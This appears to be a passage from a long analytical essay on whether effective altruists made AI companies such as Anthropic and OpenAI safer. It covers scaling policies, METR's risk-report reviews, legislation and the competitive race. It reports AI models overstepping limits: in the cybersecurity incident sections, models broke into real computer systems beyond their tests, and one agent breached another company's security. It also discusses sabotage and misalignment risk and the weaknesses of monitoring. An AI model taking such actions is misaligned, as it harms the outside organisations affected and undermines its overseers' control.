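The movement's defenders say that effective altruists and their allies made the leading AI companies more careful than they would otherwise have been. Christiano asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by results they can verify, and the defenders' claim deserves the same test.

### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a version of this defence when he left Open Philanthropy in November 2025 to join Anthropic, where he would help write the document that sets out the character and values of Claude, the company's chatbot. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that a leading AI company can do some useful things much more easily than outsiders can, such as setting an example of how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting sensible regulation.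 He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs what Anthropic adds to racing and acceleration. He feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than about one with it.

He also thinks a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall. Someone could therefore believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and still approve of the safety researchers who work there.

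Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time. He thinks the only good excuse for trying is that someone else would do it anyway, and that a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from going ahead. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

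He also worries about the effect on people like himself. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could make them think alike or hesitate to criticise it. Their salaries and equity may bias them. Before joining, he got Anthropic to agree that he could write freely about AI, except about his own work there.

Carlsmith's comparison makes sense for someone choosing a job in 2025, when OpenAI and Google were already racing. It is less useful for judging the movement's whole record, because it takes the race as given, and Anthropic's founders had helped start it. But his list of things a leading company can do is a good guide to what the movement's defenders have to show.

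### Research inside the companies

RLHF is the best-known safety research to come out of the companies, but it also made their products much better. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is a clearer example because it has done less to help sell chatbots. In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Chris Olah, one of its founders, identified millions of patterns inside a version of Claude that corresponded to recognisable concepts. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude began describing itself as the bridge.

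Olah's team can't take credit for the whole field, because researchers elsewhere were using similar methods on small models that anyone could download. But the team could study a much larger model because it worked for the company that owned it. As Sam Marks's argument about alignment and products implies, a company without safety-minded staff would probably still have fixed the faults that annoyed its customers. But it would have had less reason to fund interpretability.

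Companies can also investigate their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

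Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth in August 2026, after noticing it had missed some transcripts while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

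A company that cared only about its reputation is unlikely to have looked so hard. The fourth case is also good evidence that outside scrutiny helps, since Anthropic found it only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. But these were failures of Anthropic's own models, and its first account of them was too favorable. According to a list of complaints from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents came from the faulty set-up rather than "misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim.

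### Responsible scaling policies

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The idea came largely from METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded and Open Philanthropy had funded. Anthropic sorted its models into safety levels and promised stricter safeguards at each higher level. It also promised to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards.

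This had at least one clear effect. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. The company tightened its security and added filters to block dangerous requests. These filters cost money and sometimes block harmless questions, so a company has a commercial reason to avoid them.

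Rivals soon published policies of the same kind. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its own stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent.

Some of this would have happened anyway. The British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its first AI summit, in November 2023, and no company wants its product linked to a biological attack. But people tied to the movement contributed the distinctive idea of deciding in advance which abilities would require which safeguards. Without them, the companies would probably have published vaguer promises, and perhaps a year or two later.

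The promises have since weakened. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Calvin criticized this change and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that had no binding rules for models Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

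Dario Amodei defended both the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because nobody in 2023 could have written perfect rules for the models of 2026, and a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But people already worried about that in 2023, and Anthropic made the promise anyway. If a company can withdraw a promise to stop once stopping looks bad for business, the promise was never worth as much as its supporters thought. The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are better evidence that involvement made AI development safer, because Anthropic put them in place.

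### METR's reviews

The third version relies more on risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough and others check the argument. An early trial of this approach, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed. Holden Karnofsky, who had overseen the grant to OpenAI, was one of the report's four authors.

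METR has since been harder to satisfy. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that its models posed very little risk by automating research.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Anthropic had argued in its August report that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that they were very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather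 than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) highlights other lapses described in the report, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring.

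| Date of review | Subject | What METR could see | METR's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Anthropic's models | Detailed arguments and evidence | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| 2026 | February report on automated research | The report and some private material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | August report on misalignment | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
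| November 2026 | August report on automated research | Extensive private data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The October judgment weakens the strongest version of the defence. If limited capabilities are the main protection, then safety work inside Anthropic has so far prevented only a small part of the catastrophic risk, at least from misalignment, and that protection disappears as companies build better models. The review was fairly light, and the reviewers saw much less than METR did for the review it published about two weeks later, so they may have underrated the safeguards or missed dangers.

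The fourth review was part of a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The main study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published without most of its most informative evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This was a sensible precaution, which OpenAI's scaling researchers could also have taken in 2020, but it means readers must take much of METR's judgment on trust.

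### Whether METR is independent

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR's people are too close to Anthropic's. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared office that hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 staff to watch a company with thousands. It refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Its recent funding included $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges's lowest-ranked objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which no bank can do to a government inspector.

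Most of these points are fair, and people do keep moving between the same few organisations. But a captured evaluator probably wouldn't have told the public that Anthropic's reports didn't prove their claims. METR's criticism became sharper between October 2025 and October 2026, so friendship evidently didn't stop it from disagreeing. METR's lack of legal power seems a more serious problem than Gyges acknowledges, because it can't make anyone respond to the dangers it describes.

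Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy and now works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their reasoning and rivals can copy methods that work. The heavily redacted November study fell short of that standard.

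METR may be effective altruism's best claim to have made AI safer. EA-linked money helped to start it, and in 2023 no company or government was offering to pay for such an organisation. Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the US Senate about AI agents that had got out of control (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Universities or accounting firms might eventually have done similar work, but they would have needed people who understood the risks and companies willing to give them access.

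### Staff who went to government

Some safety researchers took their experience into government. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined Britain's AI Security Institute and became its chief scientist. Christiano became head of AI safety at the equivalent American institute in 2024. Both governments would probably have set up such an institute after ChatGPT anyway, but they would have struggled to find people who had trained leading models and no longer worked for AI companies.

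The British institute has found real problems. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and in nine of 43 attempts the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did at the time. The institute has since changed its procedure. Its testing caused some harm, but it also exposed a danger, and the public learned about the model's behaviour only because an organisation outside Anthropic had tested it and published a report.

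### Anthropic and the law

Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. Anthropic asked for changes, mainly so that the state would hold companies responsible after a catastrophe instead of enforcing detailed standards in advance. After the bill's sponsor accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't sure. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

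A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder law that makes companies publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic played a "key role" and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The endorsement very likely helped, because opponents could no longer say that every leading company found such rules unworkable. But advocates outside the companies, some of them also linked to effective altruism, had pushed for both bills, so the movement can take some credit for SB 53 even if Anthropic made no difference.

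The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is harder to defend. Politico later published it, in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the Frontier Act, another proposed federal law, and thinks it was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Calvin complained that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

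| Proposal | Main provisions | Anthropic's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Safety plans, shutdown ability and lawsuits by the state | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Published safety policies, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Endorsed it | In force since January 2026 |
| Draft federal bill (2026) | Federal safety rules, a narrow power to block models and limits on state laws | Wrote and circulated it | Amodei admitted that the part on state laws was too broad |

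Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that Congress treats a bill circulated by a company as the company's request. He thought Cimino had missed the main objection. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than no bill.

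Amodei later also conceded that his team had gone beyond its task and that he hadn't read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He admitted the section on state laws was too broad, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He promised Anthropic would support compulsory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow self-improving AI, and rules that could delay or block a dangerous model. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

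If he keeps those promises, Anthropic will be asking for much stricter rules than SB 53. But the draft is evidence of what the company was willing to show Congress when it didn't expect the public to read it. It seems odd that the chief executive hadn't read a bill on the subject he calls most important.

In his broader reply to Calvin, Amodei said Anthropic had made many sacrifices for safety. His examples included SB 53, its strict biological filters, its support for limits on chip exports and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were large but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Sacrifices are good evidence that a company is sincere but weaker evidence of safety, because a company can make them and still be moving too fast.

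### Pressure from within

In 2026, more of the companies' own staff began saying publicly that development was too fast, and some issued a statement asking the White House for a slowdown. According to Perrigo (2026) in *The AI Tipping Point*, the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew public attention to AI safety.

Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, explained his decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He said many of his former colleagues were terrified of the systems they were building. They felt trapped because continuing could mean taking part in enormous harm, but less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

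Benton doesn't think Anthropic is uniquely bad. He thinks that even holding AI progress at its current pace could be a win, but that an agreement among companies to restrain themselves might break competition law. He also doubts that politicians will act while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies. He left to join METR and help give outsiders that view.

Defenders can fairly count these warnings as a benefit of having safety-minded people inside. Because Coxon and Benton knew the companies from within, politicians and reporters found their warnings harder to dismiss than an outsider's blog post. But Benton's decision to leave also undermines the hope that such people can fix a company by working there. He had been on the safety team of perhaps the most safety-minded of the leading companies, and he decided he could do more from outside. The staff who went to the White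 House also seem to have thought their employers wouldn't slow down enough on their own.

### More careless, or only later

If every safety-minded employee had left the leading companies in 2025, the companies would almost certainly have become more careless. They would still have filtered out embarrassing answers and tried to stop hackers, because customers and courts punish those failures. But fewer people would have searched millions of old transcripts for bad behaviour, or invited METR to criticise the results. The companies might have behaved more like Elon Musk's xAI, which published no safety tests when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. Marks, at Anthropic, called this reckless. One release by one company is weak evidence, though, and Meta took part in METR's study despite having few ties to effective altruism.

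It is less clear whether AI development would have been more dangerous if these people had never joined the industry. OpenAI might have built GPT-3 later, and Anthropic would not exist. Google would probably have led for longer. It had strong language models before ChatGPT but was slow to release them, partly to protect its brand. With Google ahead, AI might have arrived later and companies might have been more careful about embarrassing products, but they might also have thought much less about how AI could escape human control and been less prepared for a catastrophe.

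So the defence depends on whether the extra preparation reduces the risk by more than the lost time adds to it. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that the risk of catastrophe would have been 20% without the movement's people, and that their work cuts it by a tenth, or two percentage points. If each month of acceleration adds 0.1 points, the work makes up for 20 months. Greenblatt's guesses for the acceleration caused by EA-linked staff at OpenAI range from six months to three years, so the work would more than offset his lowest guess but not his highest. If the work cuts the risk by only a hundredth, it makes up for two months.

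METR's October review suggests that most of any such reduction in risk hasn't happened yet. The testing, the safety policies and the people in government will matter most when AI is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards will then have to provide the protection that AI's limited abilities provide now, and any acceleration has left less time to improve the safeguards.

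## Whether Anthropic restrained its rivals or spurred them on

Anthropic's safety work would matter far more if its rivals copied it, and Dario Amodei started the company partly because he hoped they would. Critics think a strong new competitor made OpenAI and Google hurry instead.

### What Amodei means by a "race to the top"

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top" on safety. He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic publishes safety methods other companies can adopt, and tells the public about the risks so that people can oversee the industry better. Responsible behaviour also attracts the best researchers, so rivals have to match it or lose staff. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular good practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always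 become much more interested in the practice.

This is plausible, since AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way, so outsiders can't check the claim. Researchers also like to work with the best models and the most computing power, so the same competition for staff rewards companies that move fast.

Amodei accepts part of the critics' case. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record still justifies the strategy.

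### What early supporters thought Anthropic had promised

In March 2023, Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It might have preferred a transition to advanced AI that took centuries, but felt it had to prepare for the much faster one it expected. The publication policy kept some research private, but Anthropic did not say that it would refrain from building or selling the most capable model in the world.

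Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first large round, has recalled Amodei telling him that the company wouldn't meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Gwern wrote in March 2024 that a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with the same impression. He understood that Anthropic would build models as good as anyone's and study them privately, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to raise the standard.

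Anthropic seems never to have put this in writing, and Amodei may have been describing a plan he felt free to change. Still, two well-informed people came away from their own conversations with nearly the same idea, so it probably wasn't just wishful thinking. The belief mattered because it made people less inclined to object. *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* appeared anonymously on the EA Forum, though its author later deleted most of it. One reader replied that Anthropic's staff were probably already weighing such concerns. Another thought newcomers to AI safety liked the company by default because of its association with EA.

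### Claude, ChatGPT and the investor deck

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. This was a sacrifice, because launching a good chatbot that summer might have made Anthropic as famous as OpenAI became a few months later. It might also have started the AI boom earlier.

OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic's example. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had been preparing to release GPT-4 when its leaders heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. According to three people who were at the company, the leaders then told employees to launch OpenAI's own chatbot, which became ChatGPT, within weeks.

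This is the best evidence that Anthropic spurred a rival on, and it happened while Anthropic was holding back, because OpenAI knew that Anthropic could release a chatbot. The harm may have been modest if Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have drawn much of the same attention a few months later. But Anthropic's restraint couldn't ease the pressure on rivals while it could still release a chatbot at any moment.

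Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after other companies had caught up enough that it no longer stood out. A few weeks later, TechCrunch described a pitch to investors in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. Anthropic predicted in the pitch that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

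It's hard to reconcile this with the statement from the previous month. A company can keep its methods secret and still speed up progress by building something ten times better. The prediction was an argument for racing, and Anthropic was using it to raise money, although start-ups do exaggerate to investors and Anthropic needed a lot of money to stay relevant. No rival seems to have changed its plans because of the deck, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4 and Google was already panicking about ChatGPT. Investors did respond. Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion that September, and Google also put in money.

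### When Anthropic's models took the lead

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic published. Whatever Amodei had told Moskovitz and Gwern, the company no longer waited for others to go first. Rivals often released something similar soon after Anthropic did:

| Date | Anthropic's release | A rival's next release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | OpenAI's GPT-4o, in May 2024 |
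| October 2024 | A version of Claude that operates a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor | OpenAI's Operator, in January 2025 |
| February 2025 | Claude Code, an agent that writes software from a programmer's command line | OpenAI's Codex CLI, in April 2025, and Google's Gemini CLI, in June 2025 |

The order of events doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the later releases. Two or three months is too short to develop a new model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have been working on GPT-4o and Operator. Anthropic may have affected when OpenAI released them, as it did with ChatGPT. The command-line tools are a more convincing case of copying, because they were quick to build and closely resembled Claude Code.

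Anthropic slowed down again in 2026. It had its first Mythos models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, because they were so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (the dates are from a post by Amodei, reported in *I take responsibility*, Constantin 2026). Before June, Anthropic gave access only to a few partner organisations that defend computer systems against attack. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at this kind of hacking.

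Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is somewhat sympathetic to cynics who see these warnings as marketing. Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for the public, then two months later sold Fable, a version with guardrails. The announcement made the model sound impressive. But the delay also gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools, which would be useful whatever Anthropic's motives were.

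OpenAI later did something similar. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model over cybersecurity concerns, and in September it delayed the launch to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's example may have made this easier, but OpenAI also had its own reasons, including an incident in which one of its agents breached the security of the AI company Hugging Face.

Meanwhile Anthropic was investing heavily in faster AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports the company's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September and speeds up work on the next model. Mowshowitz, drawing on the company's share prospectus, puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. He describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as Anthropic's core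 business plan. The prospectus warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

Nathan Calvin cited several of these things against the company, along with its chip-design team. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answered that they were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. That may be true, but a leading AI company's ordinary business is to advance capabilities as fast as it can. By 2026 Anthropic showed little of the reluctance it had expressed in 2023.

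### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could hold it to its mission. The first five trustees, named in 2023, included Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson, who was then running the US branch of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement therefore had a more formal role in overseeing Anthropic than effective altruist investors had gained by funding the company.

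The Trust owns a single special share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in early October 2026:

| Who elects them | Directors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant |

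With that seat vacant, the Trust's directors held three of the six votes, and the chief executive can break a tie. So Amodei could have won a vote even if all the Trust's directors had opposed him.

The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, but the agreement governing the Trust is secret. It presumably lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust, according to loops. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees supported them. He expects the Trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

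The Trust is not publicly known to have ever stopped a release, an investment or a policy change. It didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. Trustees may have changed decisions in private, but defenders of Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board relied mainly on the same unverifiable claim.

The Trust's directors also have backgrounds in business rather than AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was Microsoft's finance chief and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Kahn reported in October that the Trust had appointed its newest trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Sensible outsiders may well stop a company from cheating its customers or ignoring the law. But to stop a model that Amodei considers safe, they would have to trust their own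 judgment over his on a technical question and risk a fight like the one at OpenAI.

### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development, but that this would require several well-funded companies at or near the frontier to take part (Futurism). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the company's explanation that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

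Amodei went further on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet. He asked for independent evaluators inside every company, limits agreed between democratic governments and the industry, and coordination with China.

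Altman agreed the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* described "subtle disagreement" from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

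Altman also made a specific promise, which is harder for a chief executive than agreeing that everyone should slow down. Amodei had said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees whether or not anyone else did, and within hours Altman publicly said OpenAI would do the same. This is how Amodei says the race to the top works, with one company introducing a safety measure and a rival matching it.

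Anthropic had less to do with OpenAI's actual pauses. On 18 August, before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Such an incident would have alarmed any company that took safety at all seriously, and the essay may only have made the pause less embarrassing.

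The US government was a bigger obstacle. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). Anthropic had itself encouraged this thinking. In a policy paper that year, it hoped that democracies would secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a close race with the Chinese Communist Party. Such a lead would leave more time for precautions, but democracies would have to move fast to build it.

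### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, and the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

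The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will matter much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of six weeks, though its model probably understates the effect a little. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will presumably start the run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

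Lifland has more hope for a less dramatic step. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

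In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Even a real pause eases the race only if rivals slow down too, and days after the announcement it was too early to tell whether they would.

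### Whether a careful company should stay in front

The day before Amodei's announcement, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, published a long critique on LessWrong. CA23 infers the company's strategy from its behaviour rather than its statements:

1. Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control.
2. It pauses there and uses up its lead on alignment research.
3. It then lets AI improve itself the rest of the way and gambles on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI.

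CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed but grants six points in its favour. Securing humanity's survival is very hard, and the strategy is one of very few complete plans for doing it. It might be the best plan if the risk of misalignment is negligible. Anthropic's models have fewer everyday alignment faults than OpenAI's, and its commercial success gives it influence over policy. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably also improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Finally, people today aren't very moral, which could give Anthropic a reason to accumulate power, though it would also be a good reason not to trust Anthropic with it.

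One of CA23's objections is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead to use up. If so, there would be almost no time for the second step of the plan. Lifland and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A month would be too short even if their estimate is ten times too long.

Amodei would reject CA23's description. He says he wants Anthropic to set an example that its rivals follow, not to finish a safe AI before they finish an unsafe one. But he rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed companies could do so safely. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an essay by an outsider, gives another reason to stay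 at the frontier, which is to have "a seat at the table" when governments and companies make the important decisions.

These are reasons to be near the front, but they don't show that Anthropic has to lead. In a footnote, Amodei says the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Yet the company commented in 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment was on Calvin's list, and Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled it better. If the footnote is right, Anthropic could have released its models a few months behind OpenAI's and kept much of its influence, which is roughly what Gwern thought it planned to do.

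Other critics object to how little Anthropic does to change the race it says it is trapped in. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to be safer than your competitors, but he insists that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change those circumstances. Ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety (*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026) complained that the company warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". Amodei's November proposals partly answer Soares, but they came only after Anthropic had become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

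A reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic with rough numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then it looks like a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

The comparison leaves out Anthropic's effect on its rivals. If Anthropic has a one in three chance of finishing first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But if its departure would ease competition enough to raise the chance of a good outcome under its rivals from 60% to 67%, staying gains nothing. OpenAI's rush to launch ChatGPT suggests that Anthropic makes its rivals less careful. The safeguards they have copied from Anthropic have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

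## How leaders of the movement judge the record

The people who funded, built or opposed these companies have given verdicts on the record that range from cautious approval to despair. Some of them spoke before the OpenAI board crisis, so the dates of their statements matter.

### Defenders of the record

Holden Karnofsky gave his best-known verdict on the OpenAI grant in early 2023, in response to a question from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that OpenAI had helped to advance and hype AI and that, all else equal, this left less time to prepare. But he thought the company had also set important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He called the question "highly debatable" and did not count the grant among Open Philanthropy's better or worse ones.

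That assessment came months before the crisis at OpenAI showed how little a board seat could do. On 18 November 2023, the day after the board dismissed Altman, one EA Forum user still thought that buying influence at OpenAI had been a good bet. Another felt "a sense of doom" and expected either a major blunder or one of the best decisions ever made. Three days later, the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. Karnofsky doesn't seem to have published a fuller assessment since, but he joined Anthropic in January 2025, so he evidently hasn't concluded that safety-minded people should avoid AI companies.

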